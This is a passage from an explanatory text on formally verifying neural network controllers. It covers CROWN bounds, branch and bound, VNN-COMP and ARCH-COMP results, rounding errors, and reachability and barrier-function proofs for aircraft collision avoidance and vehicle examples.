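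Linear bounds do record it. If z lies between −1 and 1, the graph of relu(z) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so relu(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. For the first unit this gives

relu(2x − 1) ≤ x,

and for the second

relu(1 − 2x) ≤ 1 − x.

The sum is at most x + 1 − x = 1, which proves the property without splitting anything. CROWN, the best-known method of this type, calculates such lines for a whole network. Its successor α-CROWN also adjusts their slopes to tighten the final bound. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do fast.

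In deep networks, the bounds get looser with each layer, and even linear bounds often fail to prove a true property. Branch and bound tightens them by dividing the problem and bounding each part separately. A verifier that uses only intervals can split the example at x = 0.5. The first unit then outputs 0 on the left half and at most 1 on the right, while the second outputs at most 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Both halves give y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

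The split point affects how many splits the verifier needs. If it splits at x = 0.2 instead, the left part again gives y ≤ 1. On the right part, the first unit can reach 1 and the second 0.6, so the bound is 1.6 and the verifier has to split that part again.

Branch and bound resembles the adaptive-mesh checking described earlier, but it computes bounds from the network's weights, without simulation. Splitting the input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. An image has thousands, so verifiers usually split on individual units instead, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. With enough splitting, the method is complete for ReLU networks.

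### Why no verifier is fast on every network

The Reluplex paper also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. No known algorithm is fast on all instances of such a problem.

The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. Take a puzzle made up of clauses such as "A or B or not C", in which the solver must make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. Represent the letters by inputs a, b and c between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

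relu(c − a − b)

is 1 if the clause fails, which happens only when A and B are false and C is true, and 0 if it holds. To exclude fractional inputs, add the term

a − relu(2a − 1)

for a, and a similar one for every other letter. This is 0 when a is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The sum of all these terms is 0 exactly when the input solves the puzzle. Proving that the network's output is always positive therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every such puzzle.

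Every known complete verifier therefore takes exponentially long on some networks as the number of units grows. Trained networks are unlike networks built to encode puzzles, so the theorem doesn't imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify. It also doesn't rule out fast incomplete methods such as interval bounds, which take about as long as running the network twice. Even networks built to be hard to verify may be manageable at moderate sizes. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, includes 100 networks that encode puzzles with up to 100 letters, and four tools solved all 100 in 2026.

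NP-completeness is also a milder obstacle than the undecidability that can affect closed loops. A complete verifier for ReLU networks always finishes eventually.

### From days to seconds

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on shared problems since 2020, using rented computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the competition's ACAS Xu benchmark. It has 186 instances, with four of the ten properties checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. When researchers first attempted these instances, some took days and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each, and three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) solved all 186.

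The properties the researchers had hoped to prove about these networks held in 139 instances and failed in 47, or about a quarter. For each failure, the tools produced an input that violates the property.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools again solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances in the July 2026 results, with the same verdicts. PyRAT, one of the three, proved the property about distant, slow intruders in less than three seconds for each of the 45 networks.

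Verifiers have also been applied to much larger networks, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These properties concern small changes to given images, which leave most of the network's units in a fixed state. No tool proved any property of three smaller networks that recognise traffic signs, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances. The best tool settled 38 of 60 instances from networks trained to be easier to verify, in a selection deliberately weighted towards harder instances.

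The table gives results for each year's main benchmark set. The sets differ, so counts are comparable only within a year. An answer counts as wrong or unsupported if it contradicts an accepted counterexample, or if the tool reports a violation without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Solved, 2025 | Wrong or unsupported, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Wrong or unsupported, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
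| Vibecheck | did not compete | – | 3,108 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2,679 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 559 | 2 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 1,991 | 0 |

In 2026 the main set had 3,373 instances, and α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of them. Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months.

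### When verifiers are wrong

Some verifier errors are unsurprising. SobolBox, which gave 55 of the 62 wrong or unsupported answers in 2025, samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs. Its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Of the 55 errors, 33 came from the logic puzzles, where a solution may be a single corner of a space with dozens of dimensions, so sampling can miss it.

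Other errors are ordinary software bugs. Agate, a newcomer in 2026, gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, largely because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. A tool's good record also doesn't guarantee that its next release will be as reliable. nnenum solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances in 2025, but its 2026 version missed three violations and received a penalty on one of them.

The competition's totals don't separate false alarms from false proofs, a distinction that matters greatly for a certificate. A false alarm takes up some of the engineers' time, but they can expose it by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A false proof could put an unsafe network into service, and it comes with no counterexample to check.

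The organisers usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the error counts are lower bounds. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances from two image classifiers and received full marks, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

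To catch more of these errors, the competition includes instances whose answers the designers know in advance. These include the logic puzzles and SoundnessBench, a set of networks with hidden counterexamples that the usual searches rarely find. α,β-CROWN's only penalty in 2026 came from SoundnessBench.

### Rounding errors

Even a verifier without bugs can prove something that isn't quite true of the installed network. The proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes out as 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors add them in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

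At VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples broke a property on the computer that found them but not on the one that checked them. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, first requiring counterexamples to break the property exactly and then allowing them to miss by up to one millionth. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the choice only swapped fifth and sixth place.

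The tolerance made a much larger difference to the error counts. With it, more counterexamples were valid, so more proofs appeared to be false. SobolBox went from 55 wrong or unsupported answers to 437, CORA from 2 to 20, NNV from 0 to 19, NeuralSAT from 5 to 17, and PyRAT from 0 to 2. α,β-CROWN had none with or without the tolerance.

Which count is right depends on what the property is supposed to mean. Ladner and colleagues point out that allowing a tolerance can change the answer. If the property is y ≤ 1 and the true maximum is exactly 1, a verifier can correctly prove that the property holds. But if an output within a millionth of breaking the property counts as a violation, the input x = 0 becomes a counterexample, so both answers are defensible. In 2026 the organisers therefore required each counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and they ran the network on it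 in one fixed software environment. If the output missed a violation by no more than one ten-thousandth, the tool still received its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise other tools. They acknowledge that this makes the scoring reproducible but doesn't settle what counts as a violation in borderline cases.

Rounding is harmless if a property holds by a margin larger than the rounding error. In the example with two units, the true maximum is 1 and the limit is 1.5, and no plausible rounding error in such a small network could be as large as 0.5. But a tiny error can change the network's advice wherever two scores are nearly equal. An engineer could avoid this problem by proving a stronger property, such as that the score for "clear of conflict" is always at least 0.001 above the lowest score. This works if rounding can't change the difference between two scores by that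 much.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Researchers have proposed two remedies. One is to make the verifier account for rounding. It can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range still contains the exact result. PyRAT's developers claim this guarantee for calculations on ordinary processors, but not for those on the graphics processors that make verification of large networks practical. A proof that also covers the installed network requires a bound on that network's own rounding errors.

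The other remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a second, much simpler program can check it. In the two-unit example, the proof could be the following lines.

- Every x between 0 and 1 lies between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1.
- If x ≤ 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and the second 1 − 2x, so y ≤ 1.
- If x ≥ 0.5, the second unit outputs 0 and the first 2x − 1, so y ≤ 1.

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole region and that the arithmetic in each is right, regardless of how the verifier chose the split. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding. If a bug makes the verifier skip a case, the check fails, so engineers have to trust only the checker, which can be short enough for people to review line by line. This would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, whose code an AI agent wrote.

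These proofs can be very large, because they need at least one entry for every part into which the verifier divided the problem, and hard instances can require millions. Several groups have built verifiers that produce such proofs. VNN-COMP did not yet require them in 2026, but its organisers describe doing so as a long-term goal. Even a checked proof applies only to exact arithmetic unless it includes the rounding of the installed network. A certificate that relies on network verification therefore needs both a checked proof and an analysis that covers rounding.

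### A correct output is not a safe flight

As with the k = 2 vehicle, a proof can be correct without ruling out a collision. An engineer might prove that the network always advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would have this property, but the aircraft would fly almost straight on and could hit the intruder.

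The ten ACAS Xu properties describe sensible behaviour, and the 47 failures show that even this is not guaranteed. But nobody derived the properties from the motion of the aircraft, so a network could satisfy all ten and still cause a collision. This is the main objection to certifying a policy by its outputs.

The best reply is to derive the property from the plant first, as with the rule that the toy vehicle must brake whenever d ≤ 3. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues attempted this for aircraft in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They built VerticalCAS, a simplified system loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, and trained nine networks on its table, one for each previous advisory.

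They adapted the property from Jeannin and colleagues' lenient test. An advisory passes their version if another advisory, issued one second later, could still prevent an NMAC. If a network never gives a failing advisory in a state where another would pass, it avoids every intruder that starts in a state with at least one passing advisory. The property concerns only the network's outputs, but it guarantees safety over the whole encounter as long as the aircraft move as the model assumes.

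Reluplex accepts only regions with straight edges, but an accelerating aircraft follows a parabola. The researchers therefore replaced each curve with short line segments, placed so that the region to be checked could grow but not shrink. They also divided the ownship's vertical speeds into 100 narrow ranges and assumed the worst speed in each. After they cut the result into slices, there were 42,032 queries, which Reluplex solved in 11 hours.

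It found counterexamples in 3,957 of the slices, or 9.4 per cent. In 2,605 of these, the network advised "clear of conflict" although another advisory would have passed. Some were plainly dangerous, with the two aircraft at similar heights and only seconds from losing horizontal separation. Each slice yields at most one counterexample.

Many of the other counterexamples arise because the property requires more precision than the network can achieve. In some encounters, the region where "climb" fails and the region where "descend" fails meet at a single point, and no other advisory passes nearby. To satisfy the property, the network would have to switch from one advisory to the other at exactly that point, but a network that only approximates a table will always be slightly off. Julian and colleagues considered the requirement too strict and proposed excluding states in which only one advisory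 passes from the check.

They also tested whether the straight edges caused the failures. In separate queries, they used line segments of five different lengths, placed so that the region either grew or shrank. They found 1,476 counterexamples every time, so the approximation was not the cause.

A successful check would have ruled out collisions only when the ownship starts to comply at once, because the regions left no time for a pilot to react. It would also have depended on formulas that Jeannin and colleagues derived by hand for two aircraft that never turn. Nobody has such formulas for a walking robot or a car on a wet road, so the verifier has to compute which outputs are safe in each state by following sets of states through the network and the plant together.

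## Proving that controller and plant stay safe for a fixed time

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from given initial states within a fixed time. If this set contains no unsafe states, no run from those initial states can become unsafe within that time, as long as the plant behaves as the model assumes.

This extra work is justified because safety depends on both the policy and the plant. The same network, with identical outputs, can be safe in a light car and unsafe in a loaded lorry.

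### One cycle of the calculation

A digital controller usually picks an action at regular intervals and holds it until the next decision. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles such systems by alternating between the network and the plant in a four-step cycle.

1. Enclose the network's outputs for every state in the current set, using bounds such as CROWN's.
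2. Push the states and outputs through the equations of motion until the next decision.
3. Enclose the result in a set with a simple shape.
4. Test this set against the unsafe set. If they don't meet, start the next cycle from the new set.

The sets also have to cover the time between decisions. A fast car could be in front of a post at one decision and beyond it at the next, having driven through it. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) takes the smallest convex set that contains the sets at both ends of the interval, then enlarges it by a bound on how far the motion can stray from a straight line.

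Suppose a car follows a lorry that drives at a steady speed. The car starts 20 to 21 metres behind and is 4 to 5 metres per second faster. Each second the policy halves this excess speed, and the gap then shrinks by whatever excess remains. If the car starts 5 metres per second faster, the gap shrinks by 2.5 metres, then 1.25 metres, and so on. These reductions add up to less than 5 metres, so the gap never falls below 15 metres.

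A verifier that works with simple ranges can't prove this for long. In the first cycle, it correctly calculates that the policy lowers the speed by between 2 and 2.5 metres per second. It then subtracts this range from the range of excess speeds, which pairs the slowest car with the hardest braking and the fastest car with the weakest. This gives a new excess speed of between 1.5 and 3 metres per second, but the real range is 2 to 2.5.

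| Cycle | Real excess speed (m/s) | Calculated excess speed (m/s) | Real smallest gap (m) | Calculated smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 5 | 4 to 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 17.5 | 17 |
| 2 | 1 to 1.25 | 0 to 2.25 | 16.3 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.31 | −2.25 to 2.81 | 15.3 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 0.06 to 0.08 | −5.63 to 5.77 | 15.1 | below 0 |

The real range halves every second, while the calculated range grows by 50%. After six seconds the calculated set contains a collision, so the verifier must return "unknown", even though every real car is at least 15 metres behind the lorry.

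### Why boxes grow

The ranges in this example form a box, which records the lowest and highest value of each variable. Boxes take little storage, since 24 numbers describe one for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. But a box doesn't record how the variables depend on one another, so the calculation here didn't account for faster cars braking harder. Early closed-loop verifiers often bounded the network's outputs and passed those bounds to a separate tool for the plant. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), these verifiers frequently had large over-approximation errors.

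Boxes also grow when the plant rotates a set without stretching it, which is called the wrapping effect. Rump and Kashiwagi's *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* gives a simple example. If a square rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original. Each time the verifier rotates that box by another 45 degrees and encloses it in a new upright box, the width grows by another factor of √2. After eight turns, the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

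It can make a stable system look wildly unstable. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, studies a digital filter that calculates each value from the previous two:

xₙ = 1.8 xₙ₋₁ − 0.9 xₙ₋₂ + input.

In ordinary simulation the values settle near 14. Revol then repeated the calculation with intervals, starting from a width of 0.1. The width grew to 117 after ten steps and about 10³³ after a hundred. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so the recurrence for the widths has +0.9 where the filter has −0.9, and it loses the cancellation that keeps the filter stable.

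### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A zonotope keeps the simplest kind of dependence. It describes each variable as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. In the lorry example, the excess speed at the start is 4.5 + 0.5ε. The policy lowers it by 2.25 + 0.25ε, where ε is the same unknown, so what remains is

(4.5 + 0.5ε) − (2.25 + 0.25ε) = 2.25 + 0.25ε.

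This lies between 2 and 2.5, which is the exact range. Repeating the calculation proves the car safe for as many seconds as we compute. A real network's output isn't a straight line, but a verifier can enclose it between two lines, as CROWN does, and use a new unknown to represent where the output falls between them.

In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. Rotating or stretching a zonotope gives another zonotope, so the enclosure of the rotating square doesn't grow. Other operations lose accuracy. *Over-approximating reachable tubes of linear time-varying systems* (2021) notes that the smallest convex set containing two zonotopes needn't be a zonotope, which makes it harder to tightly enclose the states reached between decisions.

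Zonotopes also can't represent curves. Let x lie between 1 and 3, and write it as 2 + ε. Then

x² = 4 + 4ε + ε².

A zonotope cannot include an ε² term, so the standard rule replaces ε² with a new unknown between −1 and 1. This gives x² a range of −1 to 9, although x² is never below 1. Because that range includes zero, a later division by x² would fail. Rump and Kashiwagi point out that plain intervals do better in this case, because they give the correct range of 1 to 9. Their remedy is to keep the plain interval alongside the zonotope and use whichever range is tighter.

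Each new unknown also increases the computation needed for later cycles. Tools therefore limit the number of unknowns, usually by merging small ones into a box, which brings back a little of the wrapping effect.

A Taylor model also captures nonlinear dependence on the unknowns. It is a polynomial in the unknowns plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. *Risk Assessment for Nonlinear Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealth Attacks* (2024) gives the rules for adding and multiplying such models. A Taylor model of order two represents 4 + 4ε + ε² exactly, so its remainder is zero. When a calculation produces terms above the chosen order, the tool bounds them and adds the bound to the remainder.

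The extra accuracy takes more computation. With 12 unknowns and polynomials of order three, each state variable has a polynomial with up to 455 terms. Testing the set against a limit requires finding the range of that polynomial, which is much harder than finding the range of a sum. The remainder is still a box, so it can grow from one cycle to the next.

### Splitting the starting set

If the calculated set becomes too large, the verifier can split the starting set into pieces and follow each separately. Smaller pieces admit fewer false combinations, and the plant's motion is closer to linear within each piece. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) describes splitting as a common way to limit the wrapping effect.

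Splitting delays the growth but does not stop it. In the lorry example, halving the range of starting speeds halves the width of the calculated range at every later second. Because the width grows by half each second, each halving delays the growth by only 1.7 seconds. A one-minute proof would need more than three billion pieces with boxes alone, but only one with the zonotope. A better description of the set can therefore help far more than extra computing power.

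The number of pieces also multiplies with each added dimension, as in a grid sweep. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by combining the forward calculation with a backward one, which works out the earlier states that lead to a given set. The combined method performed better than existing methods in the paper's experiments, but the backward calculation needs its own enclosures.

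Policies that choose among a few fixed actions require a different kind of split. If part of a set gets the advice "left" and part gets "right", the verifier must follow both. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues found in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that this can add less work than one might expect, because each split makes the sets smaller and later sets are then less likely to straddle a boundary between actions. In one encounter, though, where the intruder chases the ownship from behind, one tool kept splitting sets until it ran out of memory.

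### Proofs for collision avoidance networks

Julian and Kochenderfer divided the state space into fixed cells instead of using moving sets. They studied VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, a similar simplified system for turns. As in the cell method for failure probabilities, a verifier (here ReluVal) first listed the advisories the network could give in each cell. The method then started with all the cells where an encounter can begin, marked every cell the aircraft could enter one second later under any of those advisories, and repeated this for each following second.

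A collection of cells can have any shape, including a ring with a safe hole, which no single zonotope can match. But the method rounds up to whole cells every second, a form of re-boxing, so the researchers made the cells smallest where the aircraft are close together.

The VerticalCAS proof required 653,600 cells and 52.5 million queries to ReluVal, which took 5.5 processor-hours. It covers intruders in level flight and pilots who respond at once. It shows that the intruder is at least 390 feet above or below the ownship by the time the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The researchers then widened the limits on the ownship's acceleration until the proof failed. With 5 feet per second squared of extra freedom in each direction, 101 feet of separation remained, just above the 100 that define an NMAC. With 6, an NMAC became reachable in the calculation.

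At the last setting for which the proof succeeded, a pilot without an advisory may accelerate at up to 8 feet per second squared, less than the 10.7 allowed in the model used to produce the policy. For pilots following an advisory, the widened limits contain the full original range. The proof therefore does not cover cases where the ownship accelerates sharply before the system issues an advisory, or where the intruder climbs or descends.

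The analysis also found that many NMACs become reachable if the pilot is slow to respond and may still be following any advisory from the last three seconds. The network issues an advisory to descend, but the pilot is still following an older one to climb and passes above the intruder. The network then reverses its advisory, and the cycle repeats. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded.

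HorizontalCAS was much harder because turning is nonlinear and shifts the ownship's frame of reference. Describing the intruder by distance and bearing gave loose bounds, so the researchers trained networks that take its position on a flat grid instead. They used 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries, which took 227 processor-hours. They proved a separation of 1,046 feet, but only for an ownship that flies at 200 feet per second and turns at exactly the advised rate, and an intruder that flies at 185 feet per second and never turns.

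Small changes to these assumptions broke the proof. A slight error in the turn rates made an NMAC reachable. Networks retrained on a table with a lower penalty for alerts could tolerate errors of 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often. When both aircraft flew at the same speed, the researchers found no proof. They note that the method can't guarantee safety against an intruder at least as fast and agile as the ownship, since such an intruder can chase it. Allowing for position errors of up to 5 per cent of the distance made the ReluVal queries take about a hundred times as long. The researchers found no proof in this case either, because many cells then permitted both "strong left" and "strong right".

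*Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to 50 networks trained on an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. An open-loop test first checked whether the networks give the same advice throughout regions where the table's advice is constant. This held for 99.7 per cent of the tested volume in the median network, but only 67 per cent in the worst. The closed-loop analysis then showed that the networks avoid NMACs despite these flaws.

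Their first attempt, with 6.9 million cells, was inconclusive. With 34.6 million cells and the same networks and aircraft, they proved a separation of 1,000 feet. The assumptions were again narrow, with fixed speeds of 186 and 142 feet per second, exact turns and an intruder that flies straight. Irfan and colleagues call the assumption of exact turns restrictive and unrepresentative of real systems, so they also allowed for small errors and ran the same analysis on the original table.

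| Permitted error in turn rate (degrees per second) | Separation proved for the networks (feet) | Separation proved for the table (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 |

An NMAC requires a separation of less than 500 feet, so neither version is proven to avoid one at 0.2 degrees per second. The figures are lower bounds on the separation and may be looser for one version than the other, so they don't show that the networks are safer than the table. But they give no sign that compressing the table made it more dangerous.

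Neither study covers the ACAS Xu networks that most verification research uses. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved safety in ten encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, which involve five of the 45 networks. They let the ownship's starting position vary by 100 feet in each direction with one tool, and by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet in the other with a second tool. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) judged that verification over the whole operating range was not yet feasible.

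Even with better tools, a sound verifier can at best prove the property for part of that range, because the networks violate it in some encounters. Sheikhi and Bak simulated a million encounters drawn from the range, with both aircraft at the same altitude and the intruder flying straight. In eight of them (0.0008 per cent), the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other.

### What the tools could do in 2026

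The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares closed-loop verifiers, much as VNN-COMP compares open-loop ones. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which covers four tools and 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both use Taylor models for the plant, but CROWN-Reach encloses the network with linear bounds and JuliaReach with zonotopes. The results for immrax cover only six problems and assume that the network acts continuously, which changes some verdicts.

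The table shows a selection of results for the other three.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Aeroplane stays within limits | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds its altitude | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
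| Cart balances a pole | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

An "unknown" result does not mean that a controller is unsafe. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach returned "unknown", but CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the controller meets its specification. To report a violation, a tool has to produce a failing run. CORA looks for one by simulation, then encloses that run with reachability analysis in case rounding or step size made the simulation inaccurate.

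CROWN-Reach's quadrotor proof took about a hundred times as long as CORA's and divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after the researchers made the starting range a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables that vary, leaving a trillionth of the original volume. No tool was best on every problem. CORA failed on the double pendulum, while CROWN-Reach used 225 pieces and JuliaReach used 72.

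The solved problems were essentially the same as in 2025. The main advance was in speed, after JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries. Its double pendulum proof, for example, went from 40 minutes to 14.

None of these controllers has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Open-loop verifiers can handle some much larger networks, but a closed-loop verifier has to analyse the network again in every cycle, starting from a set that already includes the errors from all earlier cycles.

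Frequent decisions make this worse. The quadrotor's controller acts every 0.1 seconds for 5 seconds, or 50 cycles. The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and its property covers the period from 8 to 10 seconds, so the verifier has to compute 500 cycles. If each cycle widened the computed set by an unnecessary 1 per cent, the set would be 1.6 times its true width after 50 cycles and about 145 times its true width after 500. The pole-balancing target is also tight, since position, angle and angular speed must all end up within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved the property only for starting ranges 40 per cent as wide as the original ones, which together cover less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

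The docking benchmark has simple dynamics, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute its difficulty to the specification. With a limit such as "stay above 10 metres", a tool only has to find the lowest altitude in its set, which is easy for a box or a zonotope. Here the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the unsafe set has a curved boundary in four dimensions. The tool has to enclose the specification as well as the motion. A crude enclosure may compare the highest speed in a set of states with the shortest distance, even if no single state has both.

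There is also almost no room for error. A spacecraft starting at the closest point can have a speed of up to 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2 per cent is enough to make the proof fail. When the JuliaReach team halved the range of starting velocities, the limit at that point was about twice the highest speed, and the tool proved the property in seven seconds. The specification may not be the whole explanation, however, because CORA's calculated set grew out of control while its simulated runs remained stable.

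### When the time runs out

A proof that the system is safe for five seconds doesn't show that it is safe in the sixth. In the braking example, the k = 2 vehicle provably doesn't hit the wall within one step of (3, 2), but that step takes it to (1, 2), where it is certain to crash in the next step. A longer horizon would reveal the crash, but every extra second adds cycles and error. At ten decisions per second, an hour of flight takes 36,000 cycles, compared with 50 in the quadrotor benchmark.

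Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs avoid this limit because their reachable sets eventually stopped changing, 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation in VerticalCAS and 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation in HorizontalCAS. Each further cycle would return the same cells, none of them an NMAC, so the set is an inductive invariant and the proofs hold for all later times. The method doesn't guarantee that the sets will stop changing, and for most of the systems in ARCH-COMP the tools' results cover only a fixed time.

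## Proving safety for unlimited time

A cruise controller has to keep a car away from the vehicle in front for the whole trip, so a proof that covers only the first five seconds is of little use. Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs for aircraft covered unlimited time only because their computed sets happened to stop changing. The alternative is to propose a set of states at the outset and check that the closed loop can't leave it. This check only has to cover one step of the loop, however long the policy will run.

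Take the car behind the lorry, which halves its excess speed every second. A verifier that used boxes lost track of it within six seconds. Let g be the gap and w the excess speed. One second later the excess speed is w/2 and the gap is g − w/2, so the difference between them is

(g − w/2) − w/2 = g − w,

the same as before. This difference is at least 20 − 5 = 15 at the start, so it is always at least 15. The excess speed never becomes negative, so the gap never falls below 15 metres. This proof is as good for a week of driving as for a second.

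### Three conditions

An inductive invariant is a set I of states that meets three conditions.

1. Every starting state is in I.
2. No unsafe state is in I.
3. From every state in I, the next state is also in I.

The first and third conditions keep the loop inside I forever, and the second ensures that every state in I is safe. For the car behind the lorry, I contains the states in which w is at least 0 and g − w is at least 15.

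For the braking vehicle with k = 3, let I be the 14 states other than (1, 2), and let the vehicle start in any of them. The first condition then holds by definition. The second holds because the vehicle has not hit the wall in any of them. We check the third by looking up the next state of each state in I.

| Speed | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
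| v = 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| v = 2 | not in I | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |

Neither (1, 2) nor the wall appears among the next states, so I is an inductive invariant. The same set is not inductive for k = 2, because (3, 1) and (3, 2) then lead to (1, 2).

A true statement can still fail the third condition. A k = 3 vehicle that starts at (4, 2) always stays at least one cell from the wall, but "d is at least 1" is not an inductive invariant, because the state (1, 2) satisfies it and the vehicle crashes from there. The proof needs an extra fact about speed, and finding such facts is the hard part of this approach.

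### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Continuous states can't be listed in a table, so a formula has to describe the set. A barrier function h gives each state a number that is negative in every unsafe state and at least 0 in every starting state. If no trajectory can go from h ≥ 0 to h < 0, the states x with h(x) ≥ 0 form an inductive invariant.

For a plant that moves continuously, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on certifying neural controllers, use the condition

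ḣ(x) ≥ −α h(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0.

Here ḣ(x) is the rate at which h changes as the system moves, and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is near zero. If h starts at h₀ ≥ 0, it is at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

Suppose a car is p metres from a wall, travels at speed v and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It stops after v²/10 metres, so a natural barrier function is

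h(p, v) = p − v²/10,

the distance that will remain when it has stopped. While the car brakes, p falls at rate v and v falls at rate 5, so ḣ = −v + (2v/10) × 5 = 0. Since h doesn't change at all, its sign can't change either.

A Lyapunov function V shows that a system approaches a target state x*. It is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ in every step:

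V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x),

where x′ is the state that follows x. For the car behind the lorry, the target is equal speeds, V is the excess speed w, and κ is ½. After ten seconds the excess speed is less than a thousandth of what it was.

A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety. V never rises as the system runs, so if it starts below some level ρ, it stays below ρ. If every state with V(x) < ρ is safe, those states form an inductive invariant too.

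### Certificates that are neural networks

The formulas for these two cars came from simple physics. People usually don't know a suitable formula for a drone with a neural network policy, but they can train a second neural network to serve as the barrier or Lyapunov function.

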